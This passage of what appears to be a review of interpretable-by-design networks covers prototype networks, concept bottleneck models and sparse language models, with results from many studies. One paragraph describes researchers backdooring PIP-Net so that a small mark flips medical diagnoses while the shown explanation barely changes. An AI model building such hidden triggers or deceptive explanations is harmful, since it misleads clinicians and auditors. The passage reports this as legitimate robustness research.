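In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

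| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the right species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever method they used. ProtoPNet did best on this measure, but it did clearly worse than Grad-CAM at helping people choose between species, the task Kim and colleagues considered more important. ProtoTree was barely better than guessing. Participants answered 86.5% of practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree format probably wasn't what confused them.

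Kim's team also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, it was negative, but not significantly.

The participants were not bird experts, and the study simplified both prototype methods. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matches without the weights and made only the last two decisions in ProtoTree. An expert might do better with the full explanation, although pilot participants had found ProtoTree's full version overwhelming.

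The participants still wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. ProtoPNet's loss of accuracy is well below that, so by this measure people would accept the loss even though its explanations often failed to reveal mistakes.

### Birds explained by cars

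Researchers later tried to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgment. PIP-Net (2023) trains its prototypes on pairs of altered copies of the same image and rewards the network when both copies activate the same prototypes. Its last layer has few connections and no negative weights. It also drops projection and shows users the image patches that most activate each prototype. ProtoViT (2024) replaces the CNN with a vision transformer and lets one prototype consist of up to four small patches.

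Baniecki and Biecek trained three ProtoViT networks on birds in the usual way, then replaced every prototype with the closest patch from photographs of cars and retrained the last layer. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% in the most accurate network, from 86.1% to 83.6% in another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. One of these networks recognised a seabird called the least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

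The experiment is strong evidence that a network can classify well with prototypes whose pictures make no sense as explanations, even though no honest builder would choose prototypes this way and ProtoViT's normal training allows only patches from the same species. In some matches, the network paired blue feathers with blue car parts, so a prototype that looks like "the wing of this species" may respond to little more than the color blue.

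PIP-Net has no projection stage to manipulate, so Baniecki and Biecek gave it a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a small mark on an image change the answer. They used photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones, and trained the network to keep its explanation almost the same when the mark was present. With the most vulnerable CNN, the mark changed 91% of skin diagnoses, while accuracy on unmarked images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In a more aggressive version, the network displayed misleading evidence for the false diagnosis, and the attack's success rate rose to 97.3%. The explanations usually did not highlight the mark.

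An attacker needs control over training to do this. But PIP-Net also failed a test that involved no attack. Its designers had reported that it could recognise unfamiliar images and abstain. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this with their medical networks, which treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. The two researchers expected concept bottleneck models to be harder to manipulate, because people supply the labels, but did not test any.

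### Mammograms

Researchers have applied prototype networks mainly in medicine, to tissue samples, skin lesions, X-rays and brain scans. The best-known example is IAIA-BL, which Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) designed to help radiologists decide whether a breast lesion needs a biopsy. Guidelines recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so the team argued that a prediction of malignancy alone would be of little use. IAIA-BL first classifies the lesion's margin (its edge) as clearly defined, indistinct or spiky, then predicts malignancy from the margin scores.

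The team began with an ordinary ProtoPNet. It was accurate on held-out images, but often relied on parts of the mammogram that were medically irrelevant to the lesion. The team had only 1,136 images from 484 patients, too few for the model to learn to ignore those parts. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant areas on 30 images, and training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. The team also averaged each prototype's few strongest matches instead of using only the strongest, which improved performance considerably.

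*Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a shorter paper on the same model, reports that IAIA-BL classified lesion margins at least as well as ProtoPNet and an ordinary VGG-16, both of which used areas outside the lesion much more often. For malignancy, IAIA-BL's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.74 to 0.94 and 0.85 to 0.97), so the test was too small to show how far the model was behind.

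IAIA-BL also agreed with the team's radiologist about margins more closely than doctors in earlier studies agreed with one another (a kappa score of 0.74, against 0.48 to 0.65). This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, since it seems to have learned from the same radiologist's labels.

This is the most convincing use of prototypes so far, because checking where the network found its evidence exposed a real fault and led to a repair. But the repair depended on extra labels from an expert, and a heatmap from a post-hoc tool might have exposed the same fault. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) extended the model to learn prototypes at several scales, so it could pick out finer details of the margin. Both are research models, and it is unclear whether any hospital has used a prototype network in routine care.

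### Prototypes in a language model

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), from Harvard University and the company Guide Labs, applied the idea to language models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. Their design, PRISM, is mainly meant to trace a model's output to the training text behind it.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Copying ProtoPNet directly would require a weight for every pair of prototype and token. With about 50,000 tokens and 16,384 prototypes, that is some 820 million weights, more than half as many as in the largest model they trained. PRISM instead places its prototypes in the space of the transformer's final activations. It compares the final activations z with every prototype, keeps only the most similar ones (256 in the main series of models, 32 in a later run of the largest), and adds these up in proportion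 to their similarity:

z = Σ aᵢpᵢ + r

Here pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to z, and r is whatever the prototypes leave unexplained. The output layer multiplies everything by a matrix W to give a score for each token:

Wz = Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr

Each prototype therefore raises and lowers the scores of a fixed set of tokens. One prototype in the largest model responds to phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and raises the scores of "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership".

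However, the left side of the equation is what an ordinary transformer would calculate from the same activations. The prototypes split the output into readable parts without restricting it, and r is a side channel that can carry any information. PRISM is readable only to the extent that training makes r small and keeps the prototypes close to real text. In a small model trained on children's stories, with a prediction error of 1.25, removing the prototypes raised the error by 8.1, while removing r raised it by 0.64. The model clearly relies mostly on the prototypes, but an increase of 0.64 still multiplies its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, by 1.9.

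PRISM also omits projection, so a prototype is the centre of a group of similar contexts rather than a copy of one. Ley's team reasoned that a single context has only one observed next token, while a prototype should represent a range of plausible ones. Training the prototypes to be close to real contexts made them more readable and hardly changed the prediction error. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without this training, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

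The table compares PRISM with ordinary transformers of the same size, each trained on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

| Parameters and training text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
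| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

Random guessing would score about 36% on these tests, so a two-point drop is larger than it looks. The only result without a drop came from a later run with better settings, so it is hard to tell whether the drop shrinks as models grow. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's results with 10 billion. PRISM trained at 97% of the ordinary model's speed, so the extra computation per token was small by comparison.

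Ley and colleagues also tested whether changing the prototypes changes the output as expected. They found 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and subtracted five times their contribution while the model wrote 50,000 passages. Another language model rated the passages from 0 to 2 for sexual content, and the average fell from 0.67 to 0.15 with no loss of quality. This is a useful form of control, but subtracting the contributions once would have removed them, so the test partly measures the effect of pushing the model away from certain words.

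In another experiment, the researchers learned small corrections to the strengths of the active prototypes, which raised accuracy on four multiple-choice tests by an average of 2.7 points. The same method gained only 0.3 points with features from a sparse autoencoder. This difference may not show an advantage for building readable parts in from the start, because the autoencoder was trained on only 10 million tokens, a thousandth as many as the prototypes.

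PRISM traced outputs to training text about 470 times faster than a leading post-hoc method, and the two methods' top-ranked passages overlapped substantially. However, its explanations cover only the last step of the computation. They can show that a prototype for electricity favoured the word "heat", but not why the 48 preceding layers activated that prototype. Ley's team proposes putting prototypes inside those layers as well.

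## Concept bottleneck models, which decide only from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" and "hooked beak", and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. People pick the concepts and label the training images with them, so each score has an intended meaning from the start. A prototype network, by contrast, shows users two matching patches, and they have to work out what the patches have in common.

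The idea predates deep learning's success with images. In 2009, systems already recognised faces and animals from lists of attributes, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and showed how to turn almost any modern network into a concept bottleneck model.

### Three ways to train the model

The first part of the network, g, turns an image x into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The second part, f, turns the scores into an answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). An engineer can build this from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to k neurons and adding a penalty when a neuron's output doesn't match its concept.

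Koh's team compared three training methods. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's scores only when the finished model is in use. In *sequential* training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

Loss = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

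Here i indexes the images and j the concepts, yᵢ is the correct answer, and cᵢⱼ is the true label for concept j. L_Y measures the error in the answer and L_C the error in a concept. The constant λ sets the weight given to concept errors. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and as λ grows it approaches sequential training.

### Birds and knee X-rays

One of the two datasets contained 36,369 knee X-rays. The network had to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was CUB-200, the bird photographs on which Chen's group had tested ProtoPNet, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh's team took a majority vote within each species. If annotators saw black wings on more than half of the crows, every crow was labelled as having black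 wings.

The X-ray figures in the table are root-mean-square errors. The ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from simple classifiers trained afterwards on its activations.

| Training | X-rays, error in grade | Birds, wrong species | X-rays, error in concepts | Birds, wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
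| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error and even seemed to reduce it. But Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the concepts as a second task, without using them for its answer. This is the fairer baseline because it learned from the same concept labels. Its error on X-rays was 0.425, so most of the gain there probably came from the extra labels. On birds, its error rate was 16.2%, while the joint model's was 3.7 percentage points higher and the independent model's was 7.8 points higher.

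The bottleneck did help when the background was misleading. Koh's team pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of these birds, while the joint and independent models each misidentified 48.2%. Many species have black wings, for example, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck models were less likely to associate it with any one of them.

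### Correcting a concept by hand

The design's main attraction was that a user could correct the model's concept scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can set the bone spur score to zero and let the model recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept scores with the true labels. Correcting two concepts cut the error on X-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

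How much correcting the concepts helped depended on how the model was trained. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its second part had learned from true concept labels. With no corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the other two. In a joint X-ray model trained with λ reduced from 1 to 0.01, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error.

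For birds, with the standard setting of λ = 0.01, the joint model was the most accurate of the three, but corrections did not improve it. This was partly because its second part used raw scores with no fixed maximum, so the team had to choose a number to mean "definitely present". They chose the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. A version that used probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The bird results are also optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

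### How 0.61 and 0.64 can name an animal

Corrections can fail because of leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its label does not describe. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with an example about cats and dogs.

Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs, which are equally common, and its only concept is "fur". Both animals have fur, so knowing whether an animal has fur doesn't help. But joint training may teach g to output 0.61 for every cat and 0.64 for every dog. A person would read either score as "probably yes". The second part of the model can calculate 100 × (ĉ − 0.625), which is −1.5 for a cat and +1.5 for a dog, and use the S-shaped logistic function to convert this into a probability of "dog", which is 18% for cats and 82% for dogs.

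This code barely reduces concept accuracy. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −ln ĉ. If g gave both animals 0.625, the penalty would be 0.4700. With 0.61 and 0.64, it averages 0.4703. The penalty for the answer falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.20, so joint training will favour the code unless λ is enormous.

Suppose a user sees that a cat has fur and raises the score from 0.61 to 1. The second part then calculates 100 × 0.375 = 37.5 and classifies the animal as almost certainly a dog, so a true correction has turned a right answer into a wrong one.

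*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores give about the answer beyond what the yes-or-no concepts already give:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In our example, knowing that there is fur leaves an uncertainty of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 about the animal, and knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is 0.69. Leakage is a form of mutual information, which InfoGAN rewarded, but here it measures a defect. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that this defect is easy to miss because it does not lower a model's accuracy.

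### Leakage in trained models

Joint training rewards leakage by g. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect by training X-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gives an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model trained with all ten concepts. Sequential and independent models had errors much closer to those from the true concept values.

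This suggested a simple remedy, training g without reference to the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this does not always work. They trained models to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was then "no" for every image, so using them should have given no better than 50% accuracy, but a sequentially trained model reached 69%.

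The concept scores leaked extra information even though g was not trained to encode it. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so different digits get different low scores, and the second part learned to use those differences. How much information leaks this way depends on the data and on details of the network, which may explain why Margeloiu's sequential models seemed to leak less.

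Leakage gets worse when concepts are missing. In another of Mahinpei's experiments, each example had three hidden numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of the first two only. These determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise the model has to guess, so the two signs alone allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models exceeded 90%. Adding an unlabelled neuron for the missing concept did not help reliably, because the neuron often failed to represent it and sometimes carried information about the other two. Concept whitening, which removes the correlations between axes, did not prevent leakage either.

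Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps to see which pixels influenced each concept in the bird models. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. Saliency maps are unreliable evidence, as Rudin's husky example showed, and Margeloiu's team acknowledged that theirs might not suit this purpose. Later tests that blurred parts of the picture gave similar results.

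### Rounded scores, side channels and concept vectors

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to pass on only "yes" or "no". This removes the code in our example, since 0.61 and 0.64 both round to "yes". Havasi and colleagues used a version of this called a *hard* bottleneck (a *soft* one passes on the scores). It samples many yes-or-no lists from the concept probabilities and averages the resulting answers. The second part learns only from true concept labels, so it cannot learn a code.

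They also replaced the concept predictor with one that predicts concepts one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. An ordinary predictor scores each concept separately, so it can rate both "fur" and "scales" as fairly likely for the same animal. The table shows their results on birds. The first column uses a much stricter measure than Koh's, because it counts an image as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

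| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, step by step | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With Koh's setting of λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never predicted all the concepts correctly, yet it identified the species as well as any other model. Giving it the true concepts made its answers worse, while doing the same for the hard models improved theirs. The step-by-step model took roughly five times as long to train as the soft models.

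The differences were much smaller on hospital records, where the models used concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 for patients at risk of deterioration. The step-by-step model was right 48.5% of the time and the best soft model 48.0%.

Models may also have succeeded on birds by recognising the species and recalling its concepts, because Koh's majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same list. The step-by-step model got the list right about as often as it got the species right, as we would expect if it did this.

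A hard bottleneck still loses accuracy when the list lacks a concept that matters. Havasi's team addressed this by adding a side channel, a set of unlabelled yes-or-no variables z that the second part of the model also receives, so that ŷ = f(ĉ, z). When they withheld some of the bird attributes, 100 such variables made the hard model about as accurate as the soft one. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might make corrections useless, because it could carry the same information as the concept being corrected, but corrections still worked in these tests. Users can switch the side channel off to get a less accurate answer from the concepts alone, but while it is on, the concepts explain the answer only partially.

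Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represented each concept by a vector of many numbers instead of just one. Their model matched or beat networks without concepts, and corrections improved it more than they improved ordinary bottlenecks. In a later comparison, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), a concept embedding model identified 81.8% of birds and an unconstrained network 81.7%.

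Scores and vectors allow this recovery because they can carry information about the species beyond the named concepts, which is also their drawback. A yes-or-no concept can separate the species into only two groups. A score with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, enough to give each of the 200 species its own, and a vector can hold far more information. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the accuracy of concept embedding models comes from this extra information. Users see one score per concept, while the model decides from the vectors. With labels made separately for each photograph, the model was right 67.5% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the visible scores reached 52.2%, and one that received the vectors reached 68.6%, so the vectors held information that the scores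 lacked.

Blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The blurring removed evidence the model was using, and a user watching the concept scores would hardly have noticed.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, still count side-channel models as interpretable by design, though they say the explanations match the computation less closely. Some researchers go further and defend leakage. Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model needs some leakage to be both accurate and correctable. Accepting leakage is reasonable for a user who mainly wants good answers and useful corrections, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know that a decision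 was based on the listed concepts.

### What the bird labels can support

Saralajew's team also tested how accurately a model could classify birds using only the attributes visible in each photograph. The best classifier trained directly on the annotators' labels for individual images reached 37.5% accuracy. Joint bottleneck models, which must predict the attributes from pixels, do far better. The 37.5% figure is not a strict ceiling, because each image had only one paid annotator, annotators made mistakes, and a network may pick up shades of colour that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, the gap is too large to attribute to the named concepts without further evidence.

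The majority vote explains part of it. The resulting labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Mismatches often occur because a bird's pose hides its legs or tail. Koh's models matched the majority labels about 97% of the time, probably by recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes, whether or not these were visible.

To find out where the extra information about the species came from, Saralajew and colleagues rebuilt the concept predictor with BagNet, so that each score depended on one small patch of the image. They then trained a simple classifier to name the species from the scores alone. Its accuracy was 72% with scores from an ordinary CNN, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with the CNN to 90.4% with the larger patches and 76.2% with the smaller ones, because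 small patches can miss a shape or pattern. Most of the extra information had come from outside the patch that best showed the concept.

Even the patch models often relied on the wrong part of the image. With majority labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head is the most distinctive part of many birds, so the network used it to infer concepts about other parts. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found the same contrast on chest X-rays. The network used much the same region of the X-ray for every concept when all images of a class shared one list of labels, but used different regions for different concepts when each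 image had its own labels.

Better labels would make concept bottleneck models more trustworthy, but collecting them takes a lot of work. The original bird dataset has 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million judgements.

### Bottlenecks without human labels

Most work since 2022 has tried to avoid this expense. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces how the methods developed. *Post-hoc* concept bottlenecks, from 2023, add a concept layer to a finished network. For each concept, the builders collect example images and find a direction in the network's activations that separates these from other images. Despite the name, this differs from post-hoc interpretation as defined earlier, because the new model's answer passes through the concept layer.

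Some versions need no example images because they use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which can score how well a photograph fits a phrase. The phrases first came from a public database of common-sense knowledge. Later in 2023, LaBo used a language model to write them, and the *label-free* bottleneck extended the approach to image networks other than CLIP. A user could now build a bottleneck for all 1,000 ImageNet categories from only their names.

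The machine-written concepts were often poor. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) found "loud music" among the concepts that a label-free model was supposed to see in photographs. The concept scores also often failed to match the image. In the paper's method, a language model proposes concepts for each class and an object-detection network searches the training images for them. The method discards any concept the detector never finds. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that some human labelling also helps, since a model given full human labels for 340 randomly chosen images had more accurate concepts than models that relied on machine labels alone.

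### Random concepts work almost as well

The more serious problem with these methods is that the concepts may not matter. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for the common case in which both the concept layer and the final layer are linear, meaning that they only multiply and add. Suppose the image network describes a picture by d numbers, z. The model calculates k concept scores W_c z and then the answer W_F W_c z. Let the entries of W_c be random, so that the concepts have no meaning at all. The theorem concerns how closely a final layer trained on these scores can copy any linear classifier w that works directly on z. The expected squared error E is at most

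E ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) |w|² for k < d, and E = 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of z in any direction. The limit falls steadily as concepts are added, and once there are as many random concepts as dimensions, the copy is perfect.

A two-dimensional example shows why. The concepts a = z₁ + 2z₂ and b = 3z₁ − z₂ are meaningless, but if the task depends only on z₁, the final layer can recover it exactly by calculating (a + 2b)/7, whatever a and b are named. This is the same freedom to mix and unmix a representation that Elhage's team described.

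Mahinpei and colleagues had seen this leakage on digits with random concepts, each a yes-or-no question about which side of an arbitrary boundary an image fell on. With one such concept, a soft model correctly classified digits as odd or even 59% of the time. With 100 it reached 92%, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. Rounding the concepts to "yes" or "no" reduced the leakage but did not end it, since 100 rounded concepts still gave 78%.

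Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with words. As concepts, they gave linear bottlenecks either Roman legal terms, such as "jurisprudentes", or strings of random letters. Both kinds of model classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, about as well as models with sensible concepts. A user of the first kind would have received a fluent explanation, in Roman legal terms, of why a photograph showed a particular animal.

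Srivastava and colleagues proposed limiting how many concepts a model may use for a prediction, and comparing models only at the same limit. Their theorem shows that five random concepts recover very little of a representation with hundreds of dimensions, so a model restricted to about five needs relevant concepts. Explanations with five entries are also short enough to read. At this limit, their method was between 4.3 and 51.1 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods, depending on the dataset and the earlier method.

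The limit does not remove leakage caused by the labels. Srivastava's method searches an image only for concepts that the language model proposed for that image's class. If "hooked beak" is on the list for hawks but not for parrots, the network learns to mark it as absent in parrots, and the concept becomes partly a detector of hawks. De Santis and colleagues found that the method still leaked for this reason.

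Tapli's team instead changed the concept layer, putting a ReLU between two linear steps so that the final layer could no longer undo it exactly. The model then reached about 85% accuracy with relevant concepts. With irrelevant concepts, accuracy fell by about 25 points to about 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

On easier image tasks, the newest concept bottleneck models are almost as accurate as unconstrained classifiers. Tapli and colleagues built a bottleneck on each of four image networks and compared it with a linear classifier trained directly on the same network's output. They also trained each bottleneck to imitate that classifier's predictions. The table gives accuracy on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, using the best of four vision-language models to score the concepts.

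| Image network | Direct classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% |

The gap was much larger on Places365, a harder set of scenes, where a bottleneck on ResNet-50 reached 35.4% and the direct classifier reached 47.3%. That bottleneck used a weaker vision-language model than the best in the table, which may explain some of the difference. On all of ImageNet, Tapli's best model reached 81.6%, below the 84.0% that LaBo reported in 2023.

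Tapli and colleagues' best model scored 86.7% on birds, against 74.3% for the label-free bottleneck of 2023. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 84.4% with human-labelled attributes and DINOv2. Much of this progress comes from stronger image networks. The 84.4% model also used joint training, the method most prone to leakage. Tapli and colleagues write that their models still need testing for leakage.

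*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reached 73.8% accuracy on birds with 112 concepts and 72.1% with 16. It describes this result as free of leakage because the model was trained sequentially, but Mahinpei's experiment with missing fours and fives showed that sequential training is not enough to prevent leakage. Sixteen yes-or-no concepts allow 65,536 combinations, more than enough to distinguish 200 species when every photograph of a species has the same labels. A short list can therefore support high accuracy on this dataset even if the network doesn't detect each attribute.

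De Santis and colleagues write that when researchers limit leakage, the best bottleneck models perform much worse than their unconstrained counterparts. In response, they combine the two approaches to interpretability by taking the bottleneck's concepts from features that an unconstrained network has already learned. They train an ordinary network, use a sparse autoencoder to find its features, and have a multimodal language model name the features and label up to 1,000 images for each. A bottleneck trained on these labels was more accurate than earlier bottlenecks that used equally few concepts.

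Concept bottlenecks seemed well suited to medicine because doctors already reason from lists of findings, and a 2018 system for diagnosing retinal disease had used a similar intermediate step before Koh's paper. But Tapli and colleagues write that the loss of accuracy discourages practitioners from using these models where accuracy is critical, which includes most of medicine. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models such as Steerling-8B, which was trained with named concepts.

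## Language models made readable by sparse activations or sparse weights

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts before training starts. Several groups working on language models have tried to do without such a list. They restrict how the network can use its neurons or weights, train it on ordinary text or code, and then try to work out what each part means.

A transformer language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called the token's residual stream, and uses the latest token's list to predict the next token. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists twice. Attention first copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward block of neurons works on each token separately.

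### Softmax linear units

Researchers at Anthropic had made almost no progress in understanding the neurons in the first feed-forward block of any model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make such neurons readable by changing the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its output. Many transformers use a function close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), which treats every neuron separately. The Anthropic team replaced it with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

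SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the block. The softmax shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one neuron leaves less for the others. With four neurons, a feature stored in one neuron as (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), keeping nearly all its strength. A feature spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), losing three-quarters of its strength. Training therefore favors giving important features their own neurons.

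With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. We would expect this if superposition helps a network. The team recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. With LayerNorm, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

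The team wanted competitive performance because it would be hard to persuade companies to spend millions of dollars more on an equally capable model that was easier to read. But the team thought a small loss of performance might be worth a major gain in readability.

To measure readability, members of the team looked at about 20 passages on which a neuron responded most strongly. Without knowing which model the neuron came from, they had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. They judged 60 neurons from each model. Among models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were readable in the SoLU models, compared with about 35% in the standard ones. At 64 layers, the largest size, the shares were 42% and 33%, or roughly 25 neurons and 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no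 SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU was not responsible for the whole gain.

Some of the readable neurons were quite specific. One responded to numbers only when they counted people. Another responded to the word "die" in German, a third to "die" in Dutch, and a fourth to "die" in Afrikaans.

However, LayerNorm also weakened the constraint. When features are spread across many neurons, SoLU shrinks all the activations, but LayerNorm scales them back up. Features that share neurons can therefore still reach the next layer, especially when no single neuron is strongly active. One member of the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely than before to be unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the recovery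 in performance. The readability scores used activations from before LayerNorm, so they missed this effect.

The team later added a note saying it had become more pessimistic about its measure. A neuron's strongest responses may share one meaning while its weaker ones do not, and SoLU encourages this pattern. Anthropic's researchers then turned to post-hoc tools. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a trained one-layer transformer.

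### Backpack models

Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, made a different part of the model readable. A Backpack gives each token in its vocabulary several *sense vectors*, usually 16, which stay the same in every context. As *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), a later application to Chinese, sets out, the model represents a text by the weighted sum

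oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of token xⱼ and the weights α are never negative. Each sense raises and lowers the scores of a fixed set of next tokens, as each of PRISM's prototypes does. But an ordinary transformer chooses the weights, and the sum doesn't explain why it chose them. The three Backpacks had 40, 100 and 170 million parameters, and the transformers inside them had 30, 70 and 124 million. The sense vectors account for almost all of the difference, which also adds computation.

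### Training with almost every weight at zero

The most ambitious attempt came from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and restricted the connections between neurons by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

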